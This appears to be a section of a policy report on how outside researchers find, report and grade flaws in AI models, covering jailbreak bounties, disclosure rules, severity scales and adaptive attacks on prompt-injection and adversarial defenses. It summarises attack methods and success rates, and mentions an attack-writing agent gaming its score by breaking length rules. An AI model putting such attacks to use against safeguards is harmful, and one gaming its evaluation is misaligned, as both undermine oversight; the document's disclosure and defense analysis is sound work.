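The ChatGPT attack shows the value of having many people try unusual prompts. By early August 2023, several independent researchers had stumbled on the same odd behavior, though none of them realized that the model was repeating its training data. Suppose one person in 1,000 would try the right kind of prompt. A team of 50 would have about a 5 percent chance of including such a person, whereas 10,000 users would include about ten. Recognizing the output as training data took specialists who had studied memorization for years and had no product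 to release that summer.

The last-layer attack probably owes more to outsiders' freedom to look for it. A developer's staff have little reason to work out from the outside a number they can read in a configuration file. The product team also had customers who wanted the two features. Another group, Finlayson and colleagues, discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time, which suggests that someone would soon have found it anyway, but not that this person would have worked at OpenAI.

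OpenAI would very likely have found the crude fine-tuning attack itself. It was already screening customers' data, so it must have anticipated something like it. The damage from harmless data is less obvious to test for. OpenAI was best placed to measure that damage because it had access to its customers' fine-tuned models, but the academics had a stronger incentive to publish the answer.

Outsiders were least needed to find the jailbreaks of GPT-5 and Fable 5. The GPT-5 jailbreak used known techniques that 5,000 hours of red-teaming had presumably covered. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic may well have known about requests like Amazon's and considered them harmless. Outsiders mainly added publicity in both cases,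 and in Fable 5's case they also got a hearing in Washington, which few university groups could have done.

### The missing cases

This record is far from a random sample of flaws. Failed attacks rarely get published, and developers can fix problems that their own staff find without telling anyone. Some outside findings also stay secret, because the bug bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. The record therefore leaves out private fixes, which makes developers look less competent than they are, and secret failures, which makes their chatbots look safer than they are.

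The number of missing cases could be large. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

Cooperation also distorts the public record of flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran their full extraction only on OpenAI's models because those were the only production models they had permission to attack, although Google's PaLM 2 was also vulnerable. OpenAI has more documented flaws partly because it allowed the research. A company that ignores researchers' emails or prohibits testing can have fewer flaws on record.

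A developer could estimate how many flaws in its product are still undiscovered by comparing its private list with what outsiders report. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are already marked. Suppose the developer has found 30 flaws, outsiders have found 20, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 6, or 100, of which 56 are still undiscovered. If some flaws are easier to find than others, both groups will tend to find the easy ones, and the true total will be higher. Nasr and colleagues decided against using the method to count memorized text for much the same reason. Even so, a rough lower estimate would be useful. Outsiders can't calculate one because they don't know the overlap.

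## Reporting flaws: the software security model applied to AI

Over decades, software vendors, researchers and public bodies have worked out rules for handling flaws reported by outsiders. People who want AI developers to treat outside researchers better often cite them. Some of these rules suit jailbreaks well, but others rely on features of ordinary software that language models lack.

### How software security divides the work

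A software vendor tests its product before release. Once the product is in use, independent finders look for flaws the vendor missed. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay, or embargo, gives the vendor time to write a patch, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, the same period that Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI.

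Some flaws affect many companies, and the finder may not know which ones. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. It takes the report, contacts the affected vendors and arranges an embargo, but no single vendor can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. CERT/CC publishes an advisory once the vendors have fixed the flaw.

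Many vendors also pay people who find flaws in their software. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), Netscape pioneered the bug bounty in 1995, and Google, Intel, Facebook and Microsoft later ran their own.

A short embargo may rush the vendor into writing a bad patch, but a long one gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the embargo's length as set by a social planner, whose choice influences how quickly and how well the vendor fixes the flaw. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that an attacker finds the flaw, the chance that one finds it within 90 days is about 60 percent. If the daily chance is 5 percent, it reaches 51 percent in two weeks and 99 percent in 90 days. Easily found flaws should therefore have shorter embargoes, other things being equal. This probably applies to many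 jailbreaks, since anyone with an account can look for them.

### Do bounties and deadlines work?

The best-known numbers on bug bounties come from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), which examined three years of payments by Google for Chrome and Mozilla for Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
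| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average per bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

The Chrome and Firefox bounty programs each cost about as much as one employee. Network Computing reports that the study estimated Chrome's rewards at $485 a day and Firefox's at $658, compared with about $500 for a developer on a browser security team, and that it found bounties to be 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring.

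That comparison makes bounties look somewhat cheaper than they are, because the daily figures cover rewards but not the time staff spend reading reports. Bounties are also cheap partly because hunters aren't paid for unsuccessful searches. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward had received only one, and that hunting for bugs typically paid far less than a full-time salary. A hobbyist or someone building a reputation can tolerate this, but bounties are a poor way to fund a long research project.

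It is also unclear how far the browser results generalize. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) that little was known about how bounties drive the discovery of new bugs. Five years later, *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* still described the benefits of bounties as hard to quantify.

Some evidence also suggests that disclosure makes vendors act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, another source of vulnerability reports. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The paper suggests this could be because CERT/CC communicated better with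 vendors and provided valuable analysis. CERT/CC may also have taken on the more important flaws.

The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the researchers' data and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot can mislead, because flaws that people publish immediately may differ from those they report privately. Still, the 29-day figure is an estimate from software of the early 2000s and a poor guide to the size of the effect at an AI company.

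AI is now changing who can find software flaws. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop the model from finding very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top security experts can identify. These safeguards would be unnecessary if the model were no better than a competent amateur. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, treated UK AISI's spring tests of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as evidence of a trend in offensive cyber capability. It advised disclosure programs to decide how to handle AI-related reports before the number of reports grows.

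If AI models make flaws cheap to find, the 2013 comparison between a bounty and a salary will matter less, because a vendor can run the same model on its own code before release. The harder job may be deciding which of thousands of reports are real and fixing the flaws they describe.

### Permission to look

Having many outside testers helps as much in finding jailbreaks as in finding software bugs. But testing a hosted chatbot takes more cooperation from its developer than testing a program on the tester's own computer, because the chatbot's developer can see the attempts and close the account.

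In 2024, over 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor that would protect them from both lawsuits and account bans. They asked for both because a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by closing an account. The letter went to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Washington Post report.

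The campaign to protect researchers then broadened to include handling the flaws they find. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting software disclosure practices to machine learning and including flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a 34-author paper that called for researcher protections and shared systems for reporting and coordination.

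Developers have met the original request only partly. Anthropic gives participants in its biology bounty a free version of its latest model, with the live classifiers, for authorized attacks. This is a kind of safe harbor, but only for people Anthropic has accepted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that other researchers may not be protected, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the usage policies and companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security programs. A company's safe harbor for security research therefore may not clearly cover people who test its safeguards.

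### Where to send a jailbreak

As of late 2026, reporting channels depend heavily on the company and the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for jailbreaks related to the most dangerous weapons. Anthropic started its universal jailbreak bounties in 2024 and offered up to $25,000 in a later round on an unreleased system. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's current version, which runs all year and covers biological threats. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biology questions and can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer them in enough detail. OpenAI instead runs private campaigns, including ones on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply when one opens.

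OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the program covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account bans, but excludes jailbreaks. To qualify, an agent hijack must work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious attacks, since an attacker can send many malicious emails and needs only one to work.

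Other developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, where they have them. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found that they could report a particular bad answer but not describe a method of attack.

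Under SpaceXAI's bounty rules, reports about its models go to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper reported the universal jailbreak to that address in 2025 and got only an automated reply. So he had contacted the right part of the company, and a researcher without personal contacts there would have had nowhere obvious to go next.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Some of the longest still left out information developers need, such as the exact model version and whether the reporter reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the flaw was already public,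 although report recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. This is worrying because the people they consulted were much better connected than most users who come across a flaw.

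#### FLARE-AI

The team's response was FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one form into a standard report for several recipients. It accepts any kind of flaw and works roughly as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions, on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
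3. Otherwise, the reporter fills in six required fields and up to 30 in total. The tool shows only the questions that are relevant to the case.
4. It produces a report that other software can read and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it. The reporter can send it to them or just download it.

By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its servers, where a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

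Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how the tool connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC staff and an AI security team at the same institute review the reports and can contact other vendors whose products may have the same weakness. They can also issue a CVE identifier, a standard catalog number that lets different organizations refer to the same flaw.

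For now, FLARE-AI is better evidence of what researchers want than of what works. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations were receiving reports directly when the tool launched in July 2026. Security researchers had tested early versions by filing reports on real flaws, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the more important test of whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

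An easier form will also attract more bad reports. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* describes specialists' concerns about how to filter out irrelevant reports and get support from bodies with enough authority to validate the rest. It also describes a US bill that would have NIST set standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

### Grading the flaw

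Software companies have a common rating system, CVSS, to help them decide which reported flaws to fix first. AI developers have mostly graded jailbreaks on their own private scales. Anthropic's biology bounty, for instance, pays according to an internal rubric and at the company's sole discretion.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade reported flaws leniently, since they like to advertise that their models withstand attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and even his organization finds that labs dispute the severity of the flaws it reports. Gleave is a party to these disputes, but so are the developers, and they also decide how severe a flaw is.

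After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it on July 3, two days after the model's return. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader adds up scores for four things:

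- Capability gain, or how much further the jailbreak takes an attacker than tools that are already available.
- Breadth, or how many different targets and tasks the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Graders can raise the level, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. This limits one way a company could understate a finding's severity, though the company could still give low scores to begin with.

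Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero, even though the model's behavior is the same, because every scanner detects the flaw and the jailbreak no longer helps an attacker.

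This is sensible, but it happens to support Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. If, as Anthropic said, other public models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, the capability gain would be about zero and the finding would be CJS-0. The result depends on which other tools the grader tries and how thoroughly, so it would be better if someone other than the developer made the comparison.

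In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar scale. Tom's Hardware noted the strong resemblance in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the scale. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

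The security program 0DIN, run by Mozilla, uses a very different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four measurements, each between 0 and 1:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.30 × subjects it works on + 0.30 × quality of the answers)

In its example, a technique works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its answers average 80 percent for quality. The score is 6.95. If the technique worked on only one of the five vendors and nothing else changed, the score would be 5.95.

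| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's draft | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Several subjects |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | 0 to 10 |
| Gain over existing tools | Central; zero ends the scoring | Central; limits the rating in both directions | Not in the formula |
| Number of vendors affected | Not one of the four scores | Not one of the four scores | A quarter of the score |

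A jailbreak that makes every major chatbot repeat easily available information could score highly on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's. Anthropic's approach seems better for deciding what to fix first, because it is closer to measuring harm. But a scale that ignores the number of vendors affected could understate a flaw that would take the whole industry to fix. Both industry drafts are limited to cyberattacks, and biology may be harder to grade, since nobody can safely check a dangerous answer by following it.

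### Fixing it

The software model fits AI worst when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer can often trace a vulnerability to a few faulty lines, change them and confirm that the exploit no longer works. A jailbreak has no such lines to fix, because the same weights produce both harmful and useful answers. Even a retrained model or classifier may fail against a reworded attack.

Google has said that it doesn't run disclosure programs for jailbreaks partly because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this explanation, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

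OpenAI's public bounty follows reasoning similar to Google's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a finding must come with clear steps for fixing it, because OpenAI wants to pay for bug fixes, not general product improvements. Many jailbreaks would fail this test even if they were very dangerous.

Google is probably right that no single report will lead to a permanent fix for jailbreaks in general. But developers can sometimes act on a particular technique quickly, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. Google's argument is also much stronger against paying for each jailbreak than against accepting reports, because a company working on a long-term solution still needs examples of what gets past its current defenses.

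An AI developer can change its hosted model for everyone at once, whereas software vendors often have to wait for customers to install a patch, which attackers can study in the meantime to work out the flaw. Embargoes on chatbot flaws could therefore be shorter in many cases. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Flaws that affect several companies are harder to handle in AI than in conventional software. When vendors share a flawed piece of software, one corrected version can often serve them all. A jailbreak may work on several models because their developers trained them in similar ways, but each developer has to make and test its own fix. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

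Developers could pass reports on to each other, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors. The forum could show whether they do by publishing how often its members use the agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask, without revealing any attacks.

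### Publishing it

Software embargoes normally end, but the non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related bounties set no date after which participants can publish. Without permission, participants in Anthropic's program can reveal that it exists and that they took part, but very little else. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

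Some of this secrecy is justified. The dangerous part of a software report is usually the method of attack, which is much less useful once the flaw is fixed. A report on a biological weapons jailbreak may also contain an answer that stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. The exact prompts can help people attack other companies' models too.

These reasons don't justify keeping everything else secret. A researcher could say that a universal jailbreak existed, how long it took to find and how many days the developer needed to fix it, without helping anyone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, in which harmful outputs and full prompts stay confidential, but researchers may tell governments and other affected developers, and may publish a general description after a fix or a set period. It's currently unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak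 to one company's bounty program may warn a second company with the same problem.

Anthropic already uses more open terms for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other vendors, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. However, the program pays nothing. Researchers therefore have a paid channel with strict secrecy and an unpaid one with much more freedom, and the subject of the jailbreak usually determines which one they use.

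Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic opened the cyber program after the government forced Fable 5 offline. They could be right, but answers about biology may also require more caution, because defenders routinely need details of software flaws and few people have a comparable need for weapons recipes.

Overly strict terms can also drive researchers away. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with its product. Some people who found jailbreaks have posted them on social media instead, where the developer and potential attackers learn about them at the same time. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell jailbreaks on a black market.

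### The clearinghouse proposal

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modeled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had checked, and grade them on one public scale with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the labs. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

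The last part may be the most valuable. If reports went through a third party, a developer could no longer keep its public record clean by ignoring them, because the delay would lengthen its recorded time to fix.

Some developers might not want to join a voluntary clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence, which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge a report. The clearinghouse might therefore attract only the developers that already respond to reports.

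Google's position implies a different objection, that collecting jailbreaks one at a time is the wrong way to solve the problem. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a related point to WIRED about a FAR.AI comparison of companies' models. He said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Public counts could mislead if they treated every jailbreak as equal. A more heavily tested model would also look worse than a less tested one. These are reasons to publish severity and testing effort alongside the counts, and the clearinghouse could do that more credibly than a developer.

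The security risk is harder to dismiss. FLARE-AI doesn't need to store reports because it only prepares and sends them, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and checks fixes would have to keep the reports at least for a while. It would hold working attacks on several companies' models, and possibly the models' dangerous answers. It would need strong security and vetted staff, and might have to leave the most sensitive biology cases to a government body.

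Some parts of the software security model already exist for AI. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, which has decades of experience with embargoes, and the Frontier Model Forum has a draft severity scale and a channel between labs. These arrangements don't provide an independent grader for jailbreaks, a way to pay finders across companies, or a commitment by developers to accept someone else's publication deadline. That commitment is probably the hardest to get, because developers would lose the control over publication that their current bounty terms give them.

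## Independent adaptive attacks on published defenses

Outsiders need much less cooperation to test a defense described in a research paper than to test a commercial product. The paper explains the design, the code is usually public, and a researcher can run the whole system on their own hardware and publish the results without a vendor's permission. Since the late 2010s, a small group of specialists has broken dozens of these defenses, many of which had done very well in their inventors' own tests.

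### What an adaptive evaluation involves

Researchers often test their own defenses with well-known attacks. But those attacks were tuned to beat earlier systems, so they may fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call such tests necessary but of very limited use.

Random testing rarely finds unusual failures either, so the evaluator has to look for them deliberately, as an attacker would. This usually takes five steps:

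1. State the threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. The evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defense can keep a small secret, such as a random number, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. An attack that breaks the stated limits may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the inventors' claim.
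2. Find what the defense relies on. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, read each paper and its code for reasons the defense might fail. They found that complicated defenses often depend on one or two parts.
3. Build an objective, a score that the search tries to raise. A higher score has to mean a stronger attack, or even a perfect search will find inputs that score well and do nothing.
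4. Check that the search itself has not failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list warning signs. For example, an attack with full access should do at least as well as one without it, and an attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed.
5. Report the compute, the number of queries and the attacks that failed, so that readers can judge how hard the evaluator tried.

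### The record on image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors said they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. The team broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the team couldn't disprove their inventors' claims.

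One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A brightness of 0.68 has the same code. A very small change to that pixel has no effect on the classifier, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker's search no direction. But under the threat model, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031, which is enough to raise 0.68 to 0.711. That turns the seventh digit into a one and changes the classifier's input, even though the gradient was zero.

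Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the real encoding forwards but computing gradients as if its steps were a smooth curve. Their attack cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, to zero, from 50 percent under the inventors' own attack. The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80 percent accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30 percent, well below the roughly 50 percent that adversarial training achieved alone.

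The inventors' results already contained a warning sign. Attack images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67 percent, while their white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80 percent.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them using existing techniques. Many of the developers had tested their defense with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The team contacted all the developers before publishing, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

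This result was rather discouraging because the defenses' inventors had been trying to follow the advice. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, wrote that the defenses had failed in basically the same way as before. Some papers argued at length that their defenses weren't masking gradients when they were.

Mistakes in evaluating a defense can be very simple. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defense published at a top security conference. The original evaluation's attack had raised the classifier's accuracy from 92 to 100 percent instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

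### Twelve language-model defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations of language-model defenses are worse than those of image defenses were a decade earlier. Teams often test against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a general attack such as GCG with little compute. Part of the problem is how much compute GCG needs. With its usual settings, it makes 256,000 queries to produce one 20-token suffix.

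The team attacked twelve defenses. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate filter, and two run a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Against each one, the team used the methods it thought most likely to work, from four families:

- Gradient-based search, as in GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices writing attacks and learns from its scores.
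- Evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts.
- Human attackers, recruited through an online contest.

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for the defenses the team tested with evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard prompt injection.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
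|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A team that tested its defense only with that attack on that model could have reported an attack success rate of zero for a defense that did nothing.

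Most of the twelve defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. The paper on MetaSecAlign, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, reported 2 percent on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96 percent. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98 percent of requests against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of this design and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the defense.

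More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison somewhat favors people, since they had many independent attempts at each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

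### Why inventors rarely break their own defenses

Carlini gives three reasons for the poor evaluations he saw in 2020, and they probably still apply.

Attacking a system well is a different skill from building one, and many machine learning researchers haven't learned it. Few reviewers have. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so some inevitably went to reviewers who couldn't judge the evaluation.

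Researchers also have an incentive not to break their own defenses, because someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result that is hard to publish. Carlini doesn't think people cheat, but they have limited time and no one makes them spend it on these attacks.

Outsiders' incentives are only slightly better. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically don't consider breaking a single defense a research contribution. Published attacks therefore tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen defenses at once and identify a common failure. These papers are good, but a defense that doesn't fit into one of these groups can go years without a serious test. In October 2025, the survey *Agentic AI Security* found that most work on defending agents still used only static attacks.

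### Are lab employees independent?

*The Attacker Moves Second* has fourteen authors, nine of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The rest were at ETH Zurich, Northeastern University, the contest organizer HackAPrompt and a security company. Carlini, who was at Anthropic by then, also co-wrote the 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers, so the field's most influential checks depend on quite a small group of people.

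Lab employees are mostly independent of the academics whose defenses they test, and they have no obvious stake in whether those defenses work. In this case, the team also attacked defenses connected to its own members. Six members worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's Model Armor was among the defenses they broke. Chawin Sitawarin had co-written the StruQ paper, and Sander Schulhoff had written a guide to prompt sandwiching.

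The choice of targets is a better reason for concern. The team left out CaMeL, a defense that five of its members helped develop. CaMeL plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, so attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This explanation is reasonable, and the team also left out IPIGuard, a similar defense by other researchers. The team said that such designs suit only some tasks and that testing them would require different scenarios. Still, someone with no connection to CaMeL should run that test.

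None of the twelve defenses came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose employees couldn't have tested them independently.

Lab employees also have tools that academics lack. The reinforcement learning attack started from a closed model with no safety training and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. A university group could probably build something similar from an open model, but couldn't repeat the experiment exactly. The evolutionary search is much easier to repeat because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available to ordinary customers.

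### Can AI agents do it?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. That claim is less certain now that language-model agents can read code and change strategy.

The first large test was *AutoAdvExBench*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image-classifier defenses with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46. These papers gave them 51 real implementations, and they added 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises. An agent succeeded if its attack cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

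An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defenses. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 exercises and 11 real defenses. The researchers recorded where the newer agent got stuck on the real ones:

| Stage | Defenses that reached it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly | 31 |
| Obtain usable gradients | 22 |
| Make a simple one-step attack work | 13 |
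| Make a full attack work | 11 |

Most failures happened before the agents began the attack itself. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. When gradients were misleading, the agents never worked out how to repair them. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

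*Claudini* (2026) describes a more successful approach, in which agents wrote general attack algorithms instead of analyzing one defense at a time. The agents could build on more than 30 published methods, propose a new one, run it, read the score and try again. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 new requests about weapons, the best published method succeeded 47.5 percent of the time, and the agents' best method succeeded 80 percent of the time.

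The agents also developed attack methods on three unrelated models, and these methods worked against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. They made it print a word chosen by the attacker in all 50 test cases, while the best older method, after automated tuning, succeeded in 82 percent. The older method had already shown that the defense was weak, so the agents' main contribution was a stronger attack.

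The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing ideas, and they did much worse without the library of published methods. One agent eventually began gaming the score, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, but this didn't help on the held-out tests. The researchers also did some of the adaptive work themselves by choosing a target output that made the safeguard skip its reasoning and declare the message safe. They left the agents to find a good way of forcing that output. The attacks also need gradients, so they don't work directly on closed models. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop in which a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks.

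### Ready-made adaptive tests

Some inventors now test their defenses with automated adaptive attacks built by others. This improves on fixed lists of attacks, but the search is often short. *APEX* (2026) describes a defense for agents that its inventors tested with three open-source attacks, one of them limited to five attempts per case. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the median successful search took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. Stopping after five queries would have missed more than half of the successes in every combination.

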